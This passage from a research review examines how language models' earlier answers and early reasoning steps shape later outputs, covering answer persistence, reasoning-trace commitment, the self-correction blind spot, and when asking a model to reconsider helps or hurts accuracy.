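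The traces may also overstate the influence of earlier answers, because the researchers placed similar questions one after another. Suppose a model ignores its history and refuses 90% of the requests in one long block on weapons and 10% in an equally long block on diet. After a refusal, the next request is probably about weapons, and the model refuses it 82% of the time. After an answer, it answers again 82% of the time. The trace is 1.64, higher than any average in the study, even though no answer influenced the next.

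When the researchers shuffled the questions, the average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06. We would expect this drop if similar questions had produced much of the persistence. But it could also mean that earlier answers matter less after a change of topic, which is how Simhi and her co-authors interpret it.

A further test with Llama-3.1-8B helps separate these explanations by comparing answers to the same question when it followed different states. The two probabilities of staying in the same state now added up to between 1.03 and 1.20, and to 1.17 and 1.05 for the two sets of harmful requests. So some persistence remains when the question is the same, but it is much weaker than the main results suggest. The earlier parts of the conversations still differed in other ways, so the model's previous answer may not explain all of the remaining persistence. Planting a chosen answer in the history,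 as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong totals, would be a better test.

### A trap in the hidden states?

Simhi and her co-authors also compared hidden states at the first token of each answer. For each model and question set, they averaged the states separately for answers with and without the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, wider angles tended to accompany higher traces (rank correlation 0.78).

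The researchers call this a "geometric trap" because a wide gap between the two kinds of state makes it harder for the model to move between them. When an answer did change the behaviour, the hidden state usually turned by less than the full angle, as if some trace of the earlier state remained.

The correlation may have a simpler explanation. A refusal often opens with words such as "I'm sorry", which no ordinary answer would, while a false trivia answer can open exactly like a true one. This difference in wording alone would produce wide angles for refusals and narrow ones for false answers. Refusals also had the highest traces, so the difference between types of behaviour could account for much of the correlation. The shuffled conversations also weaken the idea of a trap, because most of the persistence disappeared even though the angles were about as wide as before. A wide angle is evidently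 not enough to hold a model in one state. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

### Practice on other people's text

Early in training, a model predicts each next token of a text someone else wrote. Even if it predicts wrongly, its next prediction starts from the correct text. When people use the model, it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning with tools, describes this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as particularly harmful for agents, because one wrong tool call can take the agent off the intended path and cause further errors. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) gives the example of a model that drifts into the wrong language early in an answer and then has to continue from text unlike anything it practised on.

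*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst case in which the total error of a model that learns by imitating a stronger one grows with the square of the text's length. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step while the text so far is correct, but gets every step wrong after its first error. Over 100 steps it makes about 5 errors on average, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't affect later steps. Over 200 steps it makes about 19, compared with 0.2. Real models often recover from a mistake, so this is an upper limit.

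Exposure bias and self-delusion both come from training on other people's text, but they have different remedies. Exposure bias is a lack of practice, so a model that had learned to continue any text perfectly would not have it. Self-delusion would remain. In prize-or-frog, the model already predicts the expert perfectly, so more records of the expert would not help. Exposure bias should make a model erratic after a mistake, while self-delusion should make it consistent and too confident, which is closer to what happens when a login assistant keeps working on expired tokens.

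Training on the model's own output can reduce both problems. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) traces this approach to DAgger, a 2011 method in which a system learns from the situations its own actions lead to.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used a simulated padlock to test how further training on a model's own games affects self-delusion. The padlock had 15 switches, and the correct settings of the last five changed with each game. The researchers first trained a small model on games played by experts who always knew the full code. The model could learn the first ten settings but had to guess the rest, and because the experts were never wrong, it predicted that the padlock would open after its own guesses too. The researchers then let the model play, marked the games in which it had not found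 the code as failures, and trained it further on those records. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had to guess the last five settings, but it no longer predicted success whenever it guessed.

Reinforcement learning also trains a language model on its own text. Suppose the login assistant is rewarded only when customers can log in again. If it guesses that expired tokens are the cause and treats the guess as settled, it fails whenever the guess is wrong. It succeeds more often in training runs where it makes the same guess but then checks the rejected credentials. Training makes this second pattern more likely, in effect teaching the model to rely on the results of its actions rather than on having taken them. Douglas and his co-authors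 suggest that this is one reason such training improves assistants, although they did not test it on full-scale language models. Sinha and colleagues likewise suggested reinforcement learning as one of two possible reasons that wrong totals did not affect their reasoning models.

The benefit depends on what the model practises. A reward for sounding helpful at each turn does not train it to question an earlier guess, and a model trained mostly on short tasks gets little practice with a hundred turns of its own work. The *Prefix Replay* paper cites evidence that the value of training on the model's own text also depends on the stage of training. A stronger model serving as teacher can give unreliable guidance once the learner's text has gone far off course, because the teacher then has to continue from mistakes it would not have made.

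## Commitment inside a single chain of reasoning

A model can settle on an approach before it finishes its first reply. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before the final answer. To test for path dependence within a reasoning trace, a researcher keeps the problem the same, changes how the trace begins, and compares the answers.

### Continuing from a wrong start

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, ran such a test as background to a method for reasoning along several paths at once. They gave problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to reason from the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They had the model attempt each problem several times and collected the attempts that ended in a wrong answer. They then kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens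 of these attempts and had the model continue from each opening 16 times. The model reached the right answer less often as the opening got longer.

The effect appeared early. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for the same model and problems that imply an average attempt of about 12,000 tokens, so even the longest opening was only about an eighth of a typical attempt.

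The openings all came from wrong answers, and a model gives more wrong answers on hard problems, so low accuracy after a wrong opening might just reflect how hard the problems are. The zero-token condition largely answers this objection, because there the model starts the same problems from scratch. If each problem counts equally at every length, difficulty cannot explain the fall in accuracy between 0 and 1,600 tokens.

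The zero-token condition doesn't remove a second kind of selection, which is that the researchers chose these openings because they had led to failure. Suppose a model begins half its attempts with a method that succeeds 80% of the time and half with one that succeeds 20% of the time. From scratch it succeeds 50% of the time. Of its failed attempts, 80% began with the worse method, so continuing from their openings gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. In general, the average success rate from the openings of failed attempts is

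V₀ − Var(V) / (1 − V₀)

Here V₀ is the chance of success from scratch, and V is the chance of success after a particular opening. Var(V), the variance of V, measures how much the openings differ in quality. In the example, 0.5 − 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.32.

The opening did cause the fall in accuracy, which would have stayed at 50% if both methods were equally good. But accuracy is certain to fall somewhat whenever openings differ in quality, and it must approach zero as the opening grows into the complete wrong answer. The useful information is how early and how steeply it falls. A fall alone does not support Wen and colleagues' suggestion that early tokens "irreversibly" commit a model to one line of thought.

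Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested openings from correct answers as well as wrong ones. They used the same small model and 131 mathematics questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. The model answered 50.3% correctly from scratch, 38.3% when given the first 30% of one of its wrong answers, and 70.3% when given the first 30% of a correct answer. Even with the opening of a wrong answer, it succeeded about three-quarters as often as from scratch.

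Larger models can show the effect too. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters scored about 20 points lower on a set of AIME problems when it started from a short, flawed opening.

### How much the first step decides

Liao and colleagues asked how well the first step of a trace predicts the final answer. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach. They then made the model answer right after the first step and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full trace.

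With a 7-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 40% lower when the first-step answer was wrong. The correlation between the correctness of the first-step and final answers was r = 0.60. The drop in accuracy was 43% on the hardest group of questions and 33% on the easiest, so differences in difficulty do not explain all of it. Some of the agreement between the two answers may be automatic, because the first step is the whole trace if the trace never contains "Alternatively", and the researchers do not mention excluding such cases.

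The 40% figure also compares wrong first steps with right ones, and a right first step may already contain the solution. In Kim and colleagues' results, for example, right and wrong openings differed by 32 points, but a wrong opening lowered the score by only 12 points compared with starting from scratch.

In a more direct test, Liao and colleagues took the closing summary of a correct solution and deleted the sentences that stated the answer. In one version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. They then started a new trace with the summary, followed by "Alternatively". The 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time when the remaining mentions were correct and 28.5% when they were altered. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell even though it wrote about 8,000 further tokens in both cases.

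The researchers also built a test from 53 contest questions, each paired with a wrong first step that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Seven of eight open models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the wrong step than without it, a difference of about two to six questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not score lower. Such tests require inserting text into the model's reasoning trace, which providers of closed models generally do not allow, so the evidence comes mostly from open models released in 2025.

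### Recovering from unhelpful thoughts

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted four kinds of text into the traces of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a complete wrong attempt at the right question

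The questions covered mathematics, science and programming. The researchers left the trace open after the inserted text, so the model could identify the problem and change its approach.

When asked directly, most of the models could tell that rambling or unrelated text was unhelpful. They were much worse at recovering from the same text inside their own reasoning trace. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points.

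Larger models sometimes did worse. When the insertion was only the first tenth of an unrelated thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The researchers read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28, the model carried on with the unrelated topic. In 29, it paused to re-evaluate at least once, but it checked only its current line of reasoning, not whether it was answering the right question.

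This result bears on both mechanisms, copying and belief. A passage about photosynthesis contains no claim about a polynomial, so a model that continues it is not simply treating an earlier guess as evidence. But a model would rarely start such a passage on its own, so the experiment tests how well a model resists text it didn't write more than how it commits to its own ideas.

### Finding the moment of commitment

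Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find the point in a text where the final answer becomes settled. They first had GPT-3.5 write an answer. At each token, they listed the likely alternatives, had the model continue 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers. The outcome distribution at token t is the average over the possible next tokens w, weighted by their probabilities:

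oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ(w)

Here oₜ(w) is the distribution of final answers if the model writes w. Suppose the login assistant has just written "I'll start with the" and has two likely next words (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Probability | Expired tokens | Stale cache | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "credentials" | 60% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| "servers" | 40% | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Weighted average | | 50% | 30% | 20% |

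Before this word, the distribution is 50%, 30% and 20%. If the assistant writes "credentials", the distribution becomes 80%, 10% and 10%, although the assistant has learned nothing new about the fault.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Less meaningful tokens can matter too. In one arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

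Abrupt changes of this kind appeared in 27% to 43% of the mathematics and general-knowledge answers, and in none of the answers to a simple coin-flipping puzzle. In most answers without one, the model favoured a single outcome throughout. An abrupt change is not necessarily a mistake, because a correct calculation should narrow the possible answers. The method uses about a million tokens per answer. GPT-3.5 did not write the long, self-correcting traces that later models produce.

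Later work suggests that early choices still matter in those traces. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that small changes to the first tokens can determine whether a model reasons straight ahead or goes back to check its work. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked multiple-choice questions about images that a model eventually got wrong. At the start, the correct option was slightly ahead, scoring 0.285 against 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option had overtaken it and stayed ahead. Selecting questions the model got wrong guaranteed that the wrong option would lead by the end, but not that it would take the lead so early.

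Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, examined 484 wrong answers from four open models. Another model, which was given the right answers, judged that 89% contained an early wrong commitment that later checks failed to correct. Having the right answer makes an early mistake easier to identify.

The researchers also cut traces at different points and restarted them. With GPT-OSS-20B, 17.5% of restarts succeeded when the cut came just before the wrong commitment, compared with 6.7% when it came at a later attempt to check or rethink. This suggests that keeping the commitment in the context reduced the chance of recovery. But the earlier cut also removed more of the failed attempt, which should itself help. More than 80% of restarts failed even without the commitment, so it was not the only obstacle.

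### Hesitating and switching too soon

Models can also abandon a good idea too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models similar to OpenAI's o1 changed approach more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and sometimes dropped promising approaches. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found more premature switching on harder problems and in wrong answers. These findings don't show that switching caused the errors, since a hard problem can lead to both switching and errors.

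In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 6,023 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Wrong answers contained twice as many words such as "wait" and "however" as right ones. When the researchers made the model less likely to produce these words, responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter and accuracy hardly changed. Much of the hesitation therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

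A model can also continue a pattern of hesitation. Inserting one "wait" into responses that had none made another "wait" about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens. The starting probability was probably very low, so the absolute increase may be small.

A model's first impression of a question can also prolong its reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made models answer without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answers the models reached after reasoning. For example, a model might guess that "r" appears twice in "strawberry" and then count three. Reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer when the guesses were further from the reasoned answer.

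To test for a causal link, the researchers trained a model on false statements about questions it had previously guessed well. Its responses were 455 tokens long, compared with 355 for a version trained on unrelated false statements. The researchers also deleted the question once the model had reached its first answer, which shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%. That result is harder to interpret, because a model without the question has less to check its answer against.

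This influence differs from path dependence. The guess comes from the question and the model's training, so it would return in a fresh start.

Hesitation and commitment can occur together. A model may recheck its arithmetic ten times without questioning the assumption behind it, so frequent use of "wait" does not show that it is considering alternatives. Reducing one problem can also worsen the other. When Kim and colleagues trained their model to recover from wrong openings, the loss after a wrong opening fell from 12.0 to 6.5 points, but the gain after a correct opening also fell, from 20.0 to 12.1.

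### Why reasoning helped with sums but not with conversations

Two earlier findings about reasoning models appear to conflict. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before replying were unaffected by wrong running totals in their history. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as other models when instructions arrived in pieces. The tasks differed in several ways:

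| | Running totals | Instructions in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Information available at each turn | Everything needed for a correct reply | Incomplete until the last piece arrives |
| Earlier replies | One number each | Often full attempts, with explanations and assumptions |
| Reason to use earlier replies | Little, since the model can add the numbers again | Users often expect the model to improve its last attempt |
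| Comparison | Correct and incorrect histories of equal length | One message and several messages |

Reasoning helps a model carry out a fully specified task, but it can't supply a fact the user hasn't yet given. After four messages of the snowball problem, even perfect reasoning gives an answer of three hours, because the user hasn't mentioned melting. When the fifth message arrives, the model could start again, but its context now contains a worked solution that seems to need only a small change. The altered summaries in Liao and colleagues' test show how strongly a plausible worked solution can mislead a reasoning model.

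Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of replies with wrong totals, while Laban and colleagues measured the full drop in performance from spreading an instruction over several turns. Reasoning models could therefore resist wrong totals and still do badly in Laban and colleagues' conversations.

A modified running-total task could test this explanation. Halfway through, the user could announce that every word beginning with a vowel counts double, including earlier words. The previous totals would then rest on an outdated assumption, although each reply would still be a single number. If reasoning models recalculated correctly, late information alone would not explain their losses in conversation, and their long earlier attempts would be a more likely cause.

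## Why asking a model to reconsider often fails

An obvious way to keep a model from settling too early is to tell it, at every step, to check its work and consider alternatives. For the login assistant, this would take one extra line in the instructions. The idea is reasonable because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims when the researchers asked about them in new sessions.

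When a model checks its work within the same session, it reads the same history that led to the mistake, and it may treat an answer differently because the answer is its own. Each review also adds text about the current approach. If a review counted as one more supporting reply in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues proposed, with the same invented values as before, four reviews would raise the probability of the current approach from 90% to 95%, halving the chance of an alternative. The model can also recheck its steps without questioning the assumption behind them, as it can in a single reasoning trace.

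Researchers have argued about whether asking a model to reconsider helps since 2023, when methods such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its answer and then rewrites it, were reported to improve results. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to guide the revision, and that others had started from needlessly weak first answers. It found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves on general tasks, and in several studies accuracy fell. The models in those studies, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, and later experiments better explain when and why reconsidering fails.

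### Four checks, or one check four times

Suppose each check catches an error with probability 30%. Four independent checks all miss it with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so at least one catches it 76% of the time. If the checks are fully correlated, all four catch the error or all four miss it, so together they catch it only 30% of the time.

Real checks probably fall in between. If a check catches 30% of errors on average, the model might be catching half of its errors 60% of the time and never catching the others. Four checks would then find 97% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall, and further checks could never raise the total above 50%.

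Better models may have a larger share of these invisible errors, because they already avoid many of the mistakes they could easily have caught. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's errors are "deeper".

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) found that errors were correlated even between attempts that did not share a conversation. They sampled 20 answers to each question and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on one option more than an even spread would produce, and on many of these questions they were all identical. Selecting questions where a wrong answer won the vote makes some clustering inevitable, but it does not require every wrong answer to be the same. Checks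 within one session share both the model and the history, so their errors are likely to be at least as correlated.

### Reflections that confirm

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces on five sets of mathematics problems from each of eight models, which had 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every point in a trace where an answer appeared, and the researchers called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. People checked 100 of the traces and judged that 94% of the marked answers had been extracted correctly.

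Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would presumably be more useful.

The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because it includes reflections that correctly confirm a right answer, and a single trace can contribute several of these. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs. If a model's first answers were right 70% of the time and reflection added 3 percentage points, it would have repaired a net one in ten of the wrong answers, which is still a low rate. The 90% figure also leaves out any approach the model dropped before it wrote down an answer.

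Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from traces that contain a lot of reflection. They trained two small models on correct solutions that either stopped at the first answer or continued to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the longer traces. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better correction afterwards.

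### Wrong answers that survive more reasoning

In a related test, Shen and Yao compared models' immediate answers with their answers after full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions; 36% on DetectBench; and 62% on MuSR, a set of puzzles about short stories. For the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B, the rates were 32%, 35% and 59%.

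The format of the tests probably explains part of the variation. MuSR questions have only a few options, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten, so a second wrong answer on MuSR is more likely to match the first by chance. The wrong answers might also return in a fresh start, like the first impressions that Dang and colleagues studied, so their persistence is not necessarily path dependence. Either way, giving the same model more time to think leaves many of its wrong answers in place.

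Qwen3-8B was also a poor judge of its own alternative answers. Shen and Yao took questions where it had confidently reached one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end. They offered it both answers, without labels and in balanced order. It chose the final answer at least 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR.

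Shen and Yao attribute this to a preference for longer reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the model reconsidered the question and reached the same conclusion. Both explanations suggest that a model asked to choose may not consider a discarded idea fairly.

### The same error from the user and from the model

Sometimes a model fails to correct an error that it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model corrects the error. When the user asks only the question and the researcher writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply, the model finishes the reply without correcting it.

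Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Accuracy is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model recovers from 90% of errors in the user's message and 30% of the same errors in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 30/90, or 67%.

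The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, and one of the three problem sets used actual mistakes made by language models. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but rarely began to. Tsui traces this to training data. In several widely used training sets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while typical examples in two sets of reasoning traces contain 30 and 170 such words.

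The blind spot also seems to depend on how the model represents the speaker. In two small models, Tsui calculated the average difference between hidden states when an error was the model's own and when it was the user's. Shifting the states towards the user's side made the models correct errors more often, while a random shift of the same size generally did not. "Wait" hardly moved the states in this direction, so it appears to work through a different mechanism.

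Tsui acknowledges that the 64.5% figure does not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct some of the rest.

The two conditions also differ in how the model can object. It can respond to an error in the user's message in a new reply, but to correct an error in its own reply, it has to interrupt itself. Tsui's design cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of whose message contains the error. A request to reconsider also gives the model a new reply, so the blind spot may be smaller in that situation.

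*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gives further evidence that a claim's apparent source affects how well a model checks it. Models found more errors in their own claims when the claims were presented as someone else's than when the models were told to distrust themselves or the claims were repeated within their reasoning. Models that were already good at finding errors gained little. The experiments had only 30 trials per setting, and someone must locate the suspect claim before the method can be used. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies a similar idea by moving the review to a separate session.

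### A mathematical model of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's hidden state and use a matrix to describe how it carries from the start of the text to the end. When the matrix acts repeatedly, disturbances fade if its spectral radius, ρ, is below 1, and some persist or grow if ρ is 1 or more.

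The first theorem states that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The second concerns words such as "Wait". It states that a word triggers correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where κ measures how strongly the word changes the hidden state.

The two theorems do not fit together. The threshold is zero at ρ = 1 and negative above it, so almost any word should trigger correction in exactly the models that have a blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range. They explain the success of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their value of 0.243 for κ. But according to the first theorem, a model with a ρ of 0.95 has no blind spot. They also estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models.

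The proof of the second theorem also derives the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ), and reverses it without a valid argument. The theory also doesn't explain why the speaker matters. It treats the user's error as a word and the model's error as a disturbance in the hidden state, but the model also receives its own words as tokens. In Tsui's experiment, the researcher inserted both errors as text.

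Petrova and Vejsiu's data also have problems. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models before any intervention, but their figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. Tsui's training-data explanation has much better support.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Hiding a model's earlier answer before asking it to decide again tests that answer's influence more directly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from the same year. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the question, told the model it could change its answer, and either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

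The second prompt also contained advice supposedly from another language model. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The prompt also included a figure for the adviser's accuracy, between 50% and 100%.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The model never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although a model's own choice contains no new information about the city. The researchers call this tendency choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology. GPT-4o and o1-preview also showed it.

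The model could have produced the same result by simply copying its earlier answer, so the researchers ran a control with a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. The model was therefore rereading the question, so copying can't be the whole explanation. But it still kept about a quarter of the planted errors, and copying could matter more on questions where it is unsure.

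A second control tested whether the bias could be explained simply by text in the context outweighing knowledge from training. The researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The bias remained about as strong. The answer changed in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

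In a third experiment, they told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with the model changing the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is nearly the reverse of sensible behaviour, because only another model's answer would be new evidence. It also fits Tsui's finding that models treat the same text differently depending on who appears to have written it.

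### How a request to reconsider can overturn a right answer

Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite problem when the advice disagreed with the model. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would require. In this example, a fall that large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with the model had almost exactly the effect it should, with a ratio of 1.1.

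The model even gave weight to an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. When this adviser disagreed and the model's first answer was hidden, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, the model switched after 85.0% of disagreements when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible.

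A request to reconsider can therefore produce either bias. After a neutral request, the model may stick with the answer already in its context, while "Are you sure?" may sound like disagreement and lead it to abandon a correct answer. The model can do either without finding an error.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both outcomes in 29 open models. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer with no new evidence. The change in accuracy is

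change = (1 − A) × R − A × H

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it overturns. Three of Zhang's cases show how the balance can go either way:

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers overturned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
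| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading comprehension | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers when they revised. The larger one overturned a much smaller share of its right answers, but it still lost accuracy because it started with many more of them. Revision raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below R / (R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers it corrects and H is the share of right answers it overturns. For the larger model, that threshold is 87%. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

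The large gain in the first row may come from a second chance to calculate rather than from finding errors. Llama-3.1-8B can solve most school mathematics problems when it writes out its working, so a first score of 17.4% suggests that it had too little room to do so on the first attempt.

The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same first answers to reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

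Newer models have not eliminated the trade-off. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, asked 13 recent models to choose between software designs using a simulator with a deliberate flaw. The flaw changed the simulator's predictions in every problem but made its recommendation wrong in only half of them. After each choice, the researchers asked the model to review it and name any flaw that mattered, but gave no new evidence. Even the strongest models sometimes rejected a correct recommendation. The review helped them return to it but introduced new errors in several other models. Often the review changed how readily a model accepted the simulator's recommendations more than it improved the model's ability to tell which ones were right.

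### Checking at every turn

Reviewing its work at every turn gives a model many more chances to make mistakes than reviewing it once. In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues had the model check its previous total before processing each new word and, if necessary, add up all the earlier numbers again.

With the checks, Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns, so the checks temporarily interrupted the build-up of errors. But the checks also filled the context window much sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without them. If a model recalculated everything at each turn, a task of 100 additions would grow to 5,050 additions.

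Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved. They had little to gain, since wrong totals in the history had not affected them. Their traces showed that they overthought the task and often failed at the verification, sometimes by making arithmetic errors while recalculating. Checking gave the same model more work to do, and here the check was longer than the step being checked.

A longer review is not a sign of better checking. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that when small models tried to correct themselves, longer output was associated with lower accuracy. Difficult problems may cause both, so this does not show that shorter reviews would work better.

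### When reconsidering works

Reconsidering is most reliable when the model receives new evidence. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction worked well in tasks with dependable outside feedback, such as programming, where the code can be run. The result of a test doesn't depend on the conversation or the model's assumptions. One test that exposes an error 80% of the time is better than four independent checks that each catch it 30% of the time, and much better than four correlated ones. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a theoretical paper, similarly argues that a system needs outside signals when one model both produces and monitors the answers.

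The feedback has to test the assumption in question. If the login assistant tests its tidied renewal function and the test passes, the pass shows that the function works, but not whether expired tokens caused the failures. Looking up the rejected credentials would answer that question. The model also has to act on the result, and coding agents that learned a stage had failed often could not repair it within two revisions.

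On some tasks, a model can usefully check its answer without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of answers made of separate parts. A model that has listed ten scientists born in Vienna can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list and makes the other nine names less relevant to each check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also argues that the value of self-correction depends on the task. A diagnosis like the login assistant's is harder to check in parts because its steps all share one assumption.

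Training can make correction more likely. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all on subjects other than mathematics, and its blind spot on his tests fell by 76.0%. Two DeepSeek models trained on 600,000 reasoning traces had an average blind spot 84.1% smaller than that of the models they were built from. Reasoning models generally had small blind spots, and some corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's message.

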